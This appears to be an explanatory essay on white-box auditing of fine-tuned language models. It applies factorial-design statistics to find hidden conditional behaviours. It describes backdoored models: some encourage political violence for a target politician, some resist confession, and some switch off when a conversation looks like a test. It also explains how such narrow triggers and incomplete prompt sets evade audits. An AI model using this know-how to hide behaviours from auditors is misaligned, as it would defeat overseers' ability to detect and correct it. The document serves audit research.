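# Which interactions a white-box audit of fine-tuned models can identify

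## Audits of model internals as factorial experiments

A white-box audit of a language model reads or changes the model's weights or activations as well as studying its outputs. Auditors use one when they suspect that training has given a model a behaviour that ordinary conversation does not bring out. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took the terms "black-box" and "white-box" from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further. They argued that the results of black-box audits depend heavily on which queries the auditor thinks of, so the auditor can miss a behaviour with a narrow trigger. Developers now audit frontier models for unwanted behaviour before public release, according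 to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026).

Many white-box audits compare activations across prompts that differ in a few chosen respects: who the prompt is about, what the user wants to do, and what the situation is. Statisticians call an experiment that varies several factors in combination a factorial experiment. They developed the arithmetic for fertiliser trials on farms, and an auditor can use it to work out, before running any prompts, which causes a given set of prompts can tell apart. Few auditors have designed their prompts with this in mind, and few report their results as factorial experiments, but a reader can often do the calculations from the published averages.

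### What the auditor subtracts

Fine-tuning is further training of a base model, which can already produce text, on a smaller and more specific set of examples. This training changes the model's weights, which then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the model computes with those weights for a particular prompt, so they change with the prompt.

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the current vectors and adds it to them. At any depth, a token's vector is the sum of its original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The vector can be hundreds of numbers long in a small model and tens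 of thousands in a large one.

In the basic procedure, the auditor writes two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on both, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, averages within each set, and subtracts one average from the other. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, describe this difference in means as the most widely used way to find the direction along which a model represents a concept. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used this method on *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours. They subtracted activations for dishonest responses from activations for honest ones, at the last token of layer 40, then added the difference back in while the model answered to see whether it became more forthcoming.

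An auditor can also keep the text fixed and vary the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text, subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the first five tokens, and averaged the differences. The average difference pointed to words from the subject of the fine-tuning. *Activation Oracles* (2025) gives a difference of this kind to another language model, which is trained to describe activations in words. Because the base and fine-tuned models saw the same prompt, the description reflects what fine-tuning changed and not what the prompt was about.

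In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an automated investigator given readings of activation differences did more than twice as well at naming the broad aim of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models. Sheshadri and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from white-box tools. On models trained with documents describing the behaviour, and with the milder of two kinds of training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent; on models trained with demonstrations, it stayed near 34 per cent. Part of the gap may come from how researchers build their test models, since mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace that the first paper relies on.

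### A model that may favour one politician

Suppose an auditor suspects that a fine-tuned model favours one politician, but only when the user wants to do something extreme, and only in a certain situation. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models close to this. They fine-tuned an open model, Qwen-2.5-Instruct, at three sizes, to encourage users towards extreme acts such as political violence or sabotage when those acts would benefit a particular politician, and to behave as an ordinary assistant otherwise. The behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of new conversations that met its conditions. Five kinds of scripted black-box probing found nothing until the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and after that they still found little. (Lamerton and Roger use "activation" for the firing of the behaviour, which has nothing to do with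 activations in the sense above.)

Their condition was evidence that the user holds extreme views which, if acted on, would help the politician. The example here adds a separate situation, so three things about the prompt can vary, and so can the model. Each of these four things the auditor varies is a factor, and each value a factor takes is a level.

| Factor | Level +1 | Level −1 |
|---|---|---|
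| Actor (A) | the politician the model may favour | another politician |
| Intent (N) | the user wants to do something extreme | the user has an ordinary request |
| Context (C) | the suspected situation, say the last week of a campaign | an ordinary situation |
| Model (M) | the fine-tuned model | a reference model, such as its base model |

A cell is one combination of levels, such as the target actor with extreme intent in an ordinary context. The auditor writes many prompts for each cell and takes a readout from the model. A readout is a number or a vector, such as the projection of an activation onto some direction or the rate at which a behaviour occurs. A cell's value is the average readout over its prompts.

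Near misses, prompts that meet only part of a trigger, are the reason to use a factorial design. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to slant its answers towards redistribution only when a prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. They trained a clean model to match the suspect model's activations on harmless text, then scored prompts by how much the two models still differed. On one version of the score, prompts that met both conditions were 7.0 standard deviations above harmless ones, and near misses were 3.7 above. This gap between full triggers and near misses was the smallest among the four backdoors they trained themselves. It is only one model, but an auditor who compared only full-trigger and harmless prompts would have attributed the whole 7.0 to the hidden behaviour.

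### Two factors, worked by hand

This example crosses actor with intent and sets context and model aside. The readouts below are invented and can be thought of as projections onto a direction that tracks encouragement.

| | Ordinary intent (N = −1) | Extreme intent (N = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Other politician (A = −1) | 1 | 3 |
| Target politician (A = +1) | 2 | 9 |

Switching to the target politician raises the readout by 2 − 1 = 1 when the request is ordinary and by 9 − 3 = 6 when it is extreme. These are simple effects, the changes in the readout when one factor changes and the others stay at stated levels. A factor's main effect is the average of its simple effects over the levels of the other factors, so the main effect of actor is (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5. The simple effects of intent are 3 − 1 = 2 with the other politician and 9 − 2 = 7 with the target, so its main effect is (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5.

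The simple effect of actor is 1 in one column and 6 in the other, so the average of 3.5 matches neither. The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Here it is 5, whether calculated from the two simple effects of actor (6 − 1) or the two simple effects of intent (7 − 2). It is also the difference between the observed 9 in the bottom right cell and the 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 we would expect if the two factors simply added up.

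By convention, the interaction is half this difference, here 2.5. Yates (1935) introduced the half in *Complex Experiments* so that main effects and interactions have equal precision, and so that adding and subtracting them recovers the differences between cells. Not everyone follows this convention, so an audit that reports 5 and one that reports 2.5 may have measured the same interaction.

An interaction is a departure from an additive law. Yates pointed out that this law "has been provisionally imposed by the statistician" and does not come from the data, so using a different scale of measurement can change the size of an interaction or remove it.

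All of these quantities are contrasts, which are weighted sums of cell averages whose weights add to zero. The main effect of actor gives weight +½ to the two target cells and −½ to the other two. The interaction gives +½ to the cells containing 9 and 1, and −½ to those containing 2 and 3. Because the weights add to zero, anything that shifts all the cells equally, such as a quirk of the prompt template, does not change a contrast.

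Yates worked through a trial on peas that shows how varying one factor while holding the other fixed can mislead an experimenter. The total yields were 317.3 with no fertiliser, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen added 47.8 without potash and only 19.6 with it, for a main effect of 33.7 and an interaction of −14.1. An experimenter who spread potash everywhere and then tested nitrogen would have found only the 19.6 and called the response trivial. The interaction was not statistically significant in this trial, so Yates described this mistake as one that could occur if the interaction were real. An auditor who runs every actor comparison under ordinary intent takes the same risk, and in the invented table would find the difference of 1 but miss the difference of 6.

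### Signs, and the step to three factors

The codes +1 and −1 turn these sums into a routine. To get the sign of a cell in an interaction, multiply its codes: the cell with the other politician (−1) and an ordinary request (−1) has sign +1 in the actor-by-intent interaction. Any effect is then

effect = (sum of sign × cell average) ÷ (half the number of cells).

The four cells can also be written as one equation, readout = 3.75 + 1.75A + 2.25N + 1.25AN, where 3.75 is the average of the four cells. Each coefficient is half the corresponding effect because going from −1 to +1 is a step of two units.

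Three prompt factors at two levels each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. The eight cell averages determine the overall average and seven effects: three main effects, three two-way interactions, and one three-way interaction.

| A | N | C | AN | AC | NC | ANC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | + | + | + | − |
| + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
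| − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| − | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| + | + | + | + | + | + | + |

Each row is a cell, and each column lists the signs for one effect. The last column is the three-factor interaction, which Yates defines as half the difference between the actor-by-intent interaction in the suspected context and the same interaction in an ordinary one. The row-by-row products of any two columns sum to zero, so when all eight cells are available, a large effect in one column does not distort the estimate of another. Adding the model as a fourth factor gives 16 cells and 15 effects.

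In the lecture notes *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, Rocke (2026) analyses a chemical pilot plant experiment with this layout, whose factors are temperature, concentration and catalyst. Raising the temperature added 12, 14, 31 or 35 units of yield, depending on the other two settings, so its main effect, the average of the four, was 23. The two catalysts were supposed to be identical products from different suppliers, and the main effect of switching between them was only 1.5. But raising the temperature added an average of 13 units with one catalyst and 33 with the other, a difference that comparing only the catalysts' average yields would have missed.

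Rocke also fits the same data with the levels coded 0 and 1, a common choice in statistical software. With the interactions included, the coefficient labelled "temperature" is then 12, which is the simple effect of temperature when both other factors are at their low level and about half of the main effect. The data and the predictions do not change, so a published "effect of actor" is hard to interpret without knowing the coding. In the invented audit, it could be reported as 1, 1.75 or 3.5.

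For a vector readout, the sums are computed coordinate by coordinate, and an interaction is itself a vector. The auditor can project each cell onto a fixed direction before computing the contrast, or project the finished contrast, and get the same result. The order does matter for distances, such as the score Haselhorst and colleagues use, which is a distance between two models' activations. A contrast of distances generally differs from the distance computed from a contrast of vectors. The factors need not be additive even though the residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, because a layer's output can depend on actor and intent jointly.

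### From barley fields to missing cells

Experimenters tested treatments in all combinations before there was a theory for doing so. Yates traces the idea to a barley field at Rothamsted, an English agricultural station, where in 1852 experimenters laid mineral fertilisers in strips one way and nitrogen in strips across them. Ronald Fisher, who worked on field trials there, later developed the theory. In *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), he rejected the rule that experimenters should investigate one question at a time, calling it "wholly mistaken" in a passage Yates quotes. One argument for a full factorial is that every plot enters every comparison, so experimenters can use the same land to answer several questions at once. The first experiment with three factors at two levels each took place at Woburn two years after Fisher's paper and tested nitrogen, potash and phosphate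 (Wishart, 1938, *Field experiments of factorial design*).

The number of cells doubles with each new factor, and in 1945 David Finney showed how to run only a chosen fraction of them. *Recent developments in the design of field experiments*, published the following year, notes that every effect then has one or more aliases, other effects that cannot be distinguished from it using the observed cells. It adds that this aliasing makes fractions of little use with fewer than five factors.

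The audit in the running example has four factors. An auditor who writes only the prompts that seem relevant and leaves the rest of the table empty is also running a fractional factorial experiment, usually without having chosen the fraction. We should therefore ask of any such audit which of the fifteen effects the auditor can compute from the observed cells without assuming that the others are zero. In the two-by-two table, without the 9, the remaining three numbers are compatible with an interaction of any size.

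## How a targeted conditional behaviour appears among the effects

Suppose the auditor has filled all eight cells and the fine-tuned model has a hidden behaviour. It raises the readout by d when the prompt combines the target politician, extreme intent and the suspected context, and changes nothing in the other seven cells. This is the simplest targeted conditional behaviour, meaning one that fine-tuning installed and that appears only when several conditions hold together. It contributes equally to all seven columns of the sign table, although an auditor might call it a three-way interaction and look for it only in the last column.

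### One active cell, eight equal coefficients

The expression (1 + A)/2 equals 1 when A = +1 and 0 when A = −1, so it works as a switch. Multiplying three such switches gives

behaviour = d × (1 + A)/2 × (1 + N)/2 × (1 + C)/2 = d(1 + A)(1 + N)(1 + C)/8.

This equals d when all three conditions are on and 0 otherwise. Multiplying out the brackets gives

behaviour = (d/8)(1 + A + N + C + AN + AC + NC + ANC).

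The average, the three main effects, the three two-way interactions and the three-way interaction all have the coefficient d/8. O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions* shows that every function of two-valued inputs has exactly one expansion in these terms, so with ±1 coding the behaviour cannot be rewritten as a pure interaction.

An effect is twice its coefficient, so each of the seven effects is d/4. With d = 8, the four target-politician cells are 0, 0, 0 and 8, which average 2, and the other four average 0, so the main effect of actor is 2. The three-way interaction is the signed sum of the cells, 8, divided by 4, which is also 2. If the readout were a behaviour rate, and the model misbehaved in 70 per cent of conversations in the trigger cell (the rate in Lamerton and Roger's models) and never elsewhere, each effect would be 17.5 percentage points.

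O'Donnell also shows that the variance across cells is the sum of the squares of all the coefficients except the average. Here the main effects account for three-sevenths of the variance, the two-way interactions for three-sevenths, and the three-way interaction for one-seventh. Each further condition halves the coefficients. For example, if the auditor adds a reference model that lacks the behaviour, there are fifteen effects, each with the coefficient d/16.

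A main effect of actor is therefore weak evidence about what kind of behaviour the model has. A model with a mild preference for the politician in every situation, which adds 2 to all four target cells, also has an actor effect of 2. The other six effects distinguish the two models, because they are zero for the mild preference and 2 for the hidden behaviour. The main effect can also be zero when the hidden behaviour is present. If the target politician ordinarily lowers the readout by 2, and the hidden behaviour adds 8 in one cell, the target cells are −2, −2, −2 and 6, which average 0.

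Extreme requests presumably change a model's activations whether or not anyone has tampered with it, and in real readouts these ordinary effects add to the behaviour's share of each column. If they are purely additive, they change only the main effects, and the four interactions stay at d/4 each. That is a strong assumption. The near misses that Haselhorst and colleagues tested scored well above harmless prompts, whereas a perfect switch would have produced no gap between the two.

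### Simple effects

The averaging that spreads the behaviour over seven columns also hides its size, which the auditor can recover from the simple effects. For the actor, with intent and context held at stated levels n and c,

simple effect of A at (n, c) = readout(A = +1, n, c) − readout(A = −1, n, c).

There are four simple effects, one for each combination of intent and context. For the hidden behaviour, they are 0, 0, 0 and d, and the main effect is their average, d/4.

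Wu (2017), in *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions*, calls this quantity a conditional main effect and allows the experimenter to fix some of the other factors and average over the rest. Averaged over the two contexts, the effect of actor is d/2 given extreme intent and 0 given ordinary intent. The average of these two values is the main effect, d/4, and half their difference is the actor-by-intent interaction, also d/4. The measured effect of the politician is therefore d/4 when the auditor fixes neither of the other conditions at its "on" level, d/2 when one is fixed, and d when both are.

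The simple effect in one pair of cells is four times as large as the main effect, which uses all eight cells, but its standard error is only twice as large if every cell average has the same independent error. An auditor who knows the trigger is therefore better off testing that one pair. Otherwise, the auditor has to find the right pair among four, or among many more if the list of candidate politicians and situations is long.

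Wu argues that simple effects, each the effect of one factor at a single level of another, are often easier to interpret than the usual main effects and interactions. In a filtration experiment, the standard analysis found five significant effects. Wu replaced four of them with two simple effects, and the new three-effect model fitted about as well. An audit could similarly find that "the politician matters when the request is extreme", which is more useful than a main effect and an interaction reported separately.

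### Coding against a baseline

Baseline coding is the 0/1 coding that Rocke tried on the pilot plant data, with 0 as the reference level. If a, n and c are the 0/1 versions of A, N and C, the hidden behaviour is d × a × n × c, so a single coefficient replaces the eight equal ones.

Substituting A = 2a − 1, and likewise for the other two factors, shows why the other seven terms vanish. The coefficient on a alone is 2 × (d/8) × (1 − 1 − 1 + 1) = 0, where the four terms come from A, AN, AC and ANC. The coefficient on a × n is 4 × (d/8) × (1 − 1) = 0. Only the three-way term remains, at 8 × d/8 = d. *$Q_B$ Optimal Two-Level Designs for the Baseline Parameterization* (Zhou and Gilmour, 2024) gives the conversion for any number of factors, in which each baseline term depends only on ±1 terms of the same or higher order. The highest-order interaction is therefore the same in both codings apart from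 a multiplier, while a "main effect" can be d/4 in the ±1 coding and zero in the baseline coding.

Banerjee and Mukerjee (2007), in *Optimal factorial designs for cDNA microarray experiments*, call the two definitions of a main effect "entirely different". With baseline coding, a main effect is the effect of changing one factor in an otherwise harmless prompt. For the hidden behaviour, this effect is zero, and changing two factors has no effect either. With ±1 coding, a main effect is the average effect of changing one factor over all the cells in the experiment, which is d/4 for the hidden behaviour.

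That average gives every cell the same weight, and the effect is d/4 because a quarter of the experiment's prompts meet both of the other conditions. Real conversations would not be spread evenly across the cells. If one in a hundred involved extreme intent, and a tenth of those took place in the suspected context, switching to the target politician would raise the average readout by d/1000.

Geneticists use the same two definitions. In *The context-dependence of mutations*, Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2015) compared the biochemists' practice of measuring mutations against one unmutated reference with the evolutionary geneticists' practice of averaging over all combinations of the other mutations. They showed that both descriptions contain the same information, and preferred the averaged one for learning the general structure of a biological system. They also pointed out that three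 mutations can interact even when measurements against a reference show no interaction between any two, which is the pattern the hidden behaviour follows.

Whether the behaviour appears as a single term also depends on which level of each factor the auditor codes as zero. If the auditor codes extreme intent as zero, using n′ = 1 − n, the behaviour becomes d × a × c − d × a × n′ × c, which has two terms. Coding the "on" level of all three factors as zero gives eight terms of size d with alternating signs. In ±1 coding, swapping the labels changes some signs but never the size of a coefficient.

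Banerjee and Mukerjee recommend baseline coding when every factor has a natural null or control level, such as the absence of a toxin. They advise against it for a factor such as gender, where the choice of baseline would be arbitrary. An ordinary request, an ordinary situation and a base model are reasonable null levels. "Another politician" is harder to defend as a null level, because baseline coding would then define the effects of intent and context by what happens with that one politician.

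### Behaviours with other conditions

A developer or an attacker could install a behaviour whose trigger is not a simple conjunction of three conditions. The table gives the ±1 coefficients for several trigger shapes. For each, the readout is d where the behaviour appears and 0 elsewhere.

| The behaviour appears when | Average | Main effects | Two-way interactions | Three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
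| A, N and C are all on | d/8 | all d/8 | all d/8 | d/8 |
| A and N are on, whatever C is | d/4 | A, N: d/4; C: 0 | AN: d/4; others 0 | 0 |
| A and N are on and C is off | d/8 | A, N: d/8; C: −d/8 | AN: d/8; AC, NC: −d/8 | −d/8 |
| at least two of the three are on | d/2 | all d/4 | all 0 | −d/4 |
| exactly one of A and N is on | d/2 | all 0 | AN: −d/2; others 0 | 0 |

"Needs only two of the three conditions" can describe either the second or the fourth row, which look very different. In the second row the context is irrelevant, so every term containing C is zero. In the fourth row any two conditions are enough, which is O'Donnell's majority function rescaled to run from 0 to d, and every two-way interaction is zero. The actor and intent still interact within each context. Their interaction is +d/2 in an ordinary context, where both must be on, and −d/2 in the suspected context, where either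 is enough. These average to zero, so an auditor who tested only pairs of factors would miss the dependence.

The third row shows a behaviour that one condition suppresses, such as one that stops when the conversation looks like a test. The switch for context becomes (1 − C)/2, so every term containing C changes sign, but no term changes size. An auditor who ran every prompt in the suppressing context would never see the behaviour.

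Only the last row truly has an interaction without main effects. Switching to the target politician raises the readout by d when the request is ordinary and lowers it by d when the request is extreme, so the two simple effects cancel. Even this result depends on the coding, because when effects are measured against a baseline, the same behaviour is d(a + n − 2an), which has two main effects of size d.

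A behaviour that is active in an odd number of the eight cells contributes to every effect, as an exercise in O'Donnell (2021), a later edition of the same textbook, shows. Each coefficient is d/8 times a sum of +1s and −1s, one for each active cell, and an odd number of such terms cannot add up to zero. The three rows with zeros have two or four active cells.

### The assumption that few effects matter

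Experimenters rarely estimate every interaction. In *Design of Experiments for Screening*, a review of methods for finding the inputs that matter, Woods and Lewis (2015) set out the working assumptions that let experimenters leave some out. Factor sparsity means only a small share of the inputs has substantial influence. Effect hierarchy means main effects and two-way interactions are more likely to be important than higher-order ones. Strong heredity means important interactions involve only factors with large main effects. Woods and Lewis report substantial evidence for effect hierarchy from physical experiments, and some evidence, mostly from industry, that strong heredity can fail.

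The hidden behaviour is compatible with factor sparsity, since only three features of the prompt matter. It also satisfies heredity, because every factor in the interaction has a main effect (unless an ordinary effect cancels it). But it violates hierarchy, because the three-way interaction is exactly as large as each main effect. *Automated Analysis of Experiments using Hierarchical Garrote* (2024) describes how analysts use hierarchy and heredity to choose between aliased effects. If an estimate mixed a main effect with the three-way interaction, an analyst following this practice would wrongly attribute all of it to the main effect, although the behaviour had contributed equally to both.

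A behaviour that occurs when exactly one of two factors is present violates heredity, the assumption that interactions are accompanied by main effects. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (2025) distinguishes strong heredity, which requires both factors in an interaction to have main effects, from weak heredity, which requires only one. This behaviour has neither main effect in ±1 coding, so software that enforces either version could not represent it correctly.

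Even with all eight cells, dropping the interactions is misleading. With d = 8 again, a fit that keeps only the average and the three main effects gives a readout of 4 in the trigger cell, where the true value is 8. It gives 2 in the three cells that meet two of the conditions and −2 in the cell that meets none, although the true value in all four is 0. The auditor would describe a model that leans slightly towards the politician, extreme requests and the campaign's last week, and would miss that the behaviour appears only when all three conditions hold.

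The reason to expect hierarchy in a chemical plant does not apply to an audit. Wu compares a main effect to a first derivative and a two-way interaction to a second derivative. When an engineer changes the settings of a smooth process by modest amounts, the higher-order terms are usually small. In an audit, however, the levels are different kinds of prompt, and whoever installed the behaviour may have chosen training examples to make it appear in one cell but not in its neighbours.

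## Which effects a set of cells can separate

The calculations so far used readouts from all eight combinations of actor, intent and context. An auditor who leaves some of these cells empty can still compute some effects, and which ones depends only on which cells are missing.

### The rule for estimability

*Estimability*, a page in the manual for the statistics package SAS, states that an effect is estimable if and only if some weighted sum of the observations has that effect as its expected value. The textbook chapter *Gauss-Markov Theory* states the same condition in terms of mean responses, which in an audit are the cell averages. If the auditor assumes nothing about how the cells are related, a readout in one cell carries no information about any other, so an effect is estimable only if the auditor has observed every cell with a non-zero weight in its contrast.

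The three-way interaction is a weighted sum of all eight cells, with weights of +¼ or −¼, so it cannot be estimated if any cell is missing. Baseline coding does not help, because it changes the weights to +1 and −1 but still uses all eight cells.

For the other six effects, the coding matters. In ±1 coding, the main effects and two-way interactions also use all eight cells, so one missing cell makes all seven effects impossible to estimate. *Balancing Weights for Causal Inference in Observational Factorial Studies* (Yu and Ding, 2023) also uses this coding. In baseline coding, a main effect uses only two cells and a two-way interaction uses four. An auditor who is missing only the trigger cell can compute all six of these effects, and for the hidden behaviour they are all correctly zero.

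Simple effects are the most robust to missing cells, since each needs just two cells. Without the trigger cell, the auditor loses only one of the four simple effects for each factor, but the three lost effects are the only ones in which the hidden behaviour appears.

The auditor can also compute the difference between any two ±1 effects when the trigger cell's readout, x, is missing. Each effect is a known number plus x/4, so x cancels when one is subtracted from another. With the hidden behaviour, the other seven readouts are 0 and every effect is x/4. The auditor then knows that the seven effects are equal, but not whether they are 0 or 20.

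We can use the rule to check published formulas. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) varies the output format, the persona and the urgency in prompts that ask for code. It defines the three-way interaction as the score with all three constraints, minus the baseline score and the change each constraint causes alone. This formula uses five cells, so it cannot be the three-way interaction, which needs all eight. In baseline coding, it is the sum of the three-way interaction and all three two-way interactions. Suppose format and persona together change the score by d, whatever the urgency, and nothing else has any effect. The formula gives d, although the three-way interaction is zero. The study's full design crosses three levels of each factor, so it includes the cells needed for the correct calculation.

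The formula measures a departure from additivity, and *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) recommends this kind of additive baseline for audits of how models treat combinations of identities. The paper tests only pairs of attributes and leaves combinations of three or more to future work.

### Filling an empty cell by assumption

An auditor can make more effects estimable by assuming that others are zero. Yu and Ding do this for observational studies in which some combinations of treatments are rare or absent: they assume that interactions above a chosen order are negligible. If the auditor assumes that the three-way interaction is zero, the missing readout is

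x = (readout with no conditions met) + (sum of the three readouts with two met) − (sum of the three readouts with one met).

This assumption gives the right answer for a model whose factors have purely additive effects. For the hidden behaviour it gives 0, the value for a harmless model, because it rules out the behaviour the auditor is looking for. Yu and Ding advise investigators to check such assumptions against knowledge of the subject, and in an audit for hidden triggers that knowledge is a reason to doubt this one.

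An analyst who relies on regression software can make the same assumption without noticing. Pashley and Bind (2021), in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, point out that a regression cannot estimate every interaction when some combinations are absent from the data. The software drops some terms, which amounts to setting them to zero, and the usual output does not make clear how this affects the remaining estimates.

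They also describe ways to estimate a main effect with one cell missing. One is to average the simple effects that are still available. If the trigger cell is missing, three simple effects of actor remain, and their average equals

A − (AN + AC + ANC)/3,

where the letters stand for the effects. Statisticians call this partial aliasing, because a fraction of each interaction is mixed into the main effect. Another option is to use only two of the three simple effects, chosen so that the main effect mixes with the three-way interaction alone. Pashley and Bind expect this to be better than mixing it with a two-way interaction, because they assume effect hierarchy. For the hidden behaviour, both estimates are d/4 − d/4 = 0. No other weighting would help, since all seven observed readouts are 0.

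### The two halves of the eight-cell table

An auditor might choose the four cells in which A × N × C is +1. Statisticians describe this half by its defining relation, 1 = ANC (many textbooks write I instead of 1). The auditor cannot estimate the three-way interaction from this half because its sign is the same in all four cells, which leaves no cells of the opposite sign to subtract.

The defining relation also gives the aliases. Multiplying both sides by A, and using A × A = 1, gives A = NC. In these four cells, the column of signs for actor is identical to the column for the intent-by-context interaction, so calculating one also calculates the other. Likewise, N = AC and C = AN. Four averages cannot determine eight unknown numbers, so each contrast estimates the sum of two aliased effects. *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta, 2024) uses a half of this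 kind as the smallest nontrivial example of a fractional design.

The table below compares the hidden behaviour (d = 8) with a model that has three ordinary main effects of 4 each and no interactions.

| A | N | C | Product ANC | Hidden behaviour | Three additive effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | − | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| − | + | − | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| − | − | + | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| + | + | + | +1 | 8 | 8 |
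| − | − | − | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| + | + | − | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| + | − | + | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| − | + | + | −1 | 0 | 4 |

The half with ANC = +1 contains the trigger cell and the three cells that meet exactly one condition. With the hidden behaviour, the apparent effect of actor is (0 + 8)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 4, which is d/2, and the apparent effects of intent and context are also d/2. Each apparent effect is the sum of a main effect of d/4 and a two-way interaction of d/4. An auditor who took all three for main effects would report three separate leanings, each twice its true size, and no interaction. No analysis of these four cells can distinguish the two models in the table, because both models have the same readouts in this half.

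The half with ANC = −1 contains the cell that meets no conditions and the three that meet two. It omits the trigger cell, so every readout and every contrast is 0. The defining relation is now 1 = −ANC, which gives A = −NC, so each contrast estimates a main effect minus a two-way interaction, d/4 − d/4 = 0. An auditor might well choose these cells, since they are a baseline and the three closest near misses.

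*Fractional Factorials*, a textbook chapter, warns that a large apparent effect may be one large effect or two smaller ones in the same direction, and that an apparent zero may be two equal effects with opposite signs. Woods and Lewis call these errors amalgamation and cancellation. Running more prompts in each cell makes the averages more precise but does not prevent either error. In Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta's example, repeating the same four combinations any number of times would not remove the aliasing.

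### Resolution

The resolution of a fraction is the number of letters in the shortest word of its defining relation, written as a Roman numeral. The halves above have resolution III, so main effects are aliased with two-way interactions but not with each other. In a resolution IV design, main effects are not aliased with two-way interactions, but some two-way interactions are aliased with one another. In a resolution V design, main effects and two-way interactions are aliased only with interactions of three or more factors.

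An auditor can easily produce a lower resolution by accident. If the auditor pairs the target politician only with extreme requests and the other politician only with ordinary ones, the defining relation is 1 = AN. Multiplying by A gives N = A, so the auditor cannot separate the effect of the politician from the effect of the request. If every prompt is about the target politician, the relation is 1 = A and the auditor cannot estimate the effect of actor.

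Resolution is a good guide only under effect hierarchy, the assumption that lower-order effects tend to be larger than higher-order ones. The hidden behaviour violates this assumption, so an audit can have a high resolution and still give the wrong answer.

### Adding the model as a factor

An auditor who adds the model as a fourth factor but can run only eight of the sixteen cells has to choose which half to run. Maghsoodloo, in a textbook chapter, recommends giving up the estimate of the highest-order interaction, which here means setting 1 = ANCM and gives resolution IV. Using any three-letter word instead would lower the resolution to III. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an industrial example of the same half, in which eight runs tested how acid concentration, catalyst concentration, temperature and monomer concentration affected a product's stability.

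Suppose the fine-tuned model has a behaviour of size d that occurs only with the target politician and extreme intent, regardless of context. The table lists the seven pairs of aliased effects and what each effect contributes.

| Effect | Alias | From the effect | From the alias | What the auditor computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | NCM | d/4 | 0 | d/4 |
| N | ACM | d/4 | 0 | d/4 |
| C | ANM | 0 | d/4 | d/4 |
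| M | ANC | d/4 | 0 | d/4 |
| AN | CM | d/4 | 0 | d/4 |
| AC | NM | 0 | d/4 | d/4 |
| NC | AM | 0 | d/4 | d/4 |

The apparent effect of context is d/4, although the true effect is zero. The half contains only one cell in which the fine-tuned model receives an extreme request about the target politician, and that cell must be in the suspected context for the product of the four codes to be +1. The matching cell in an ordinary context has a product of −1, so the auditor never runs it and cannot see that the behaviour also appears there. The other half, 1 = −ANCM, contains the matching cell instead, so the apparent effect is −d/4 and the context would seem to suppress the behaviour.

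The half 1 = ANCM has a more serious problem. It cannot separate a behaviour that needs all four conditions from the four behaviours that each need only three of them, because in its eight cells all five are active only where every condition is on. One of the five needs the politician, the intent and the context but appears equally in the reference model, so fine-tuning did not install it. An auditor could still blame fine-tuning for it, because the half never tests the reference model on the full trigger.

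Experimenters often use the other effects to decide between aliases. *Fractional Factorials* describes an experiment that varied six settings of a chromatograph, an instrument that separates mixtures, in sixteen runs. One large contrast could have been the interaction of temperature with injection volume, or of gradient time with the initial concentration of the solvent. Gradient time clearly had a main effect and concentration probably did, but temperature and volume seemed to have none, so the chapter attributes the contrast to the interaction of gradient time with concentration. This reasoning relies on heredity. It can't decide between the aliases in the audit, because all four main effects appear to be d/4 and both aliases therefore look equally plausible.

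Simple effects don't help either, because without further assumptions none of them can be estimated from a half defined by the product of all the factors. Changing one factor flips the product and gives a cell outside the half, so no two observed cells differ in only one factor. To find out whether the context matters, the auditor has to run at least one of the omitted cells.

### One contrast at a time

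An auditor can still identify some effects from an incomplete table. Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta argue that aliasing is a property of particular contrasts, not of a whole statistical model. A model for the four-factor audit with an average, four main effects and six two-way interactions has eleven unknowns, but the half 1 = ANCM has only eight cells. Different values of the unknowns therefore fit the data equally well, so the model is not identified. If the three-way interactions are zero, however, the main effects are identified, and the auditor can use them while leaving the two-way interactions unresolved.

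Their main example shows why this distinction is useful. In August 1989, Austria lengthened unemployment benefits for older workers who had rarely been unemployed, and raised benefits for people who had been on low earnings. The law determined who received what and when, so the investigators had to accept the resulting aliases. Suppose low earners' prospects also changed that month for some unrelated reason. A model that allows for this change is unidentified, because the change can't be distinguished from the effect of the higher payments. But the contrast for the longer duration of benefits can still be estimated, with the same weights as before. Similarly, a missing cell in an audit may ruin the estimate for context without affecting a comparison that does not use that cell.

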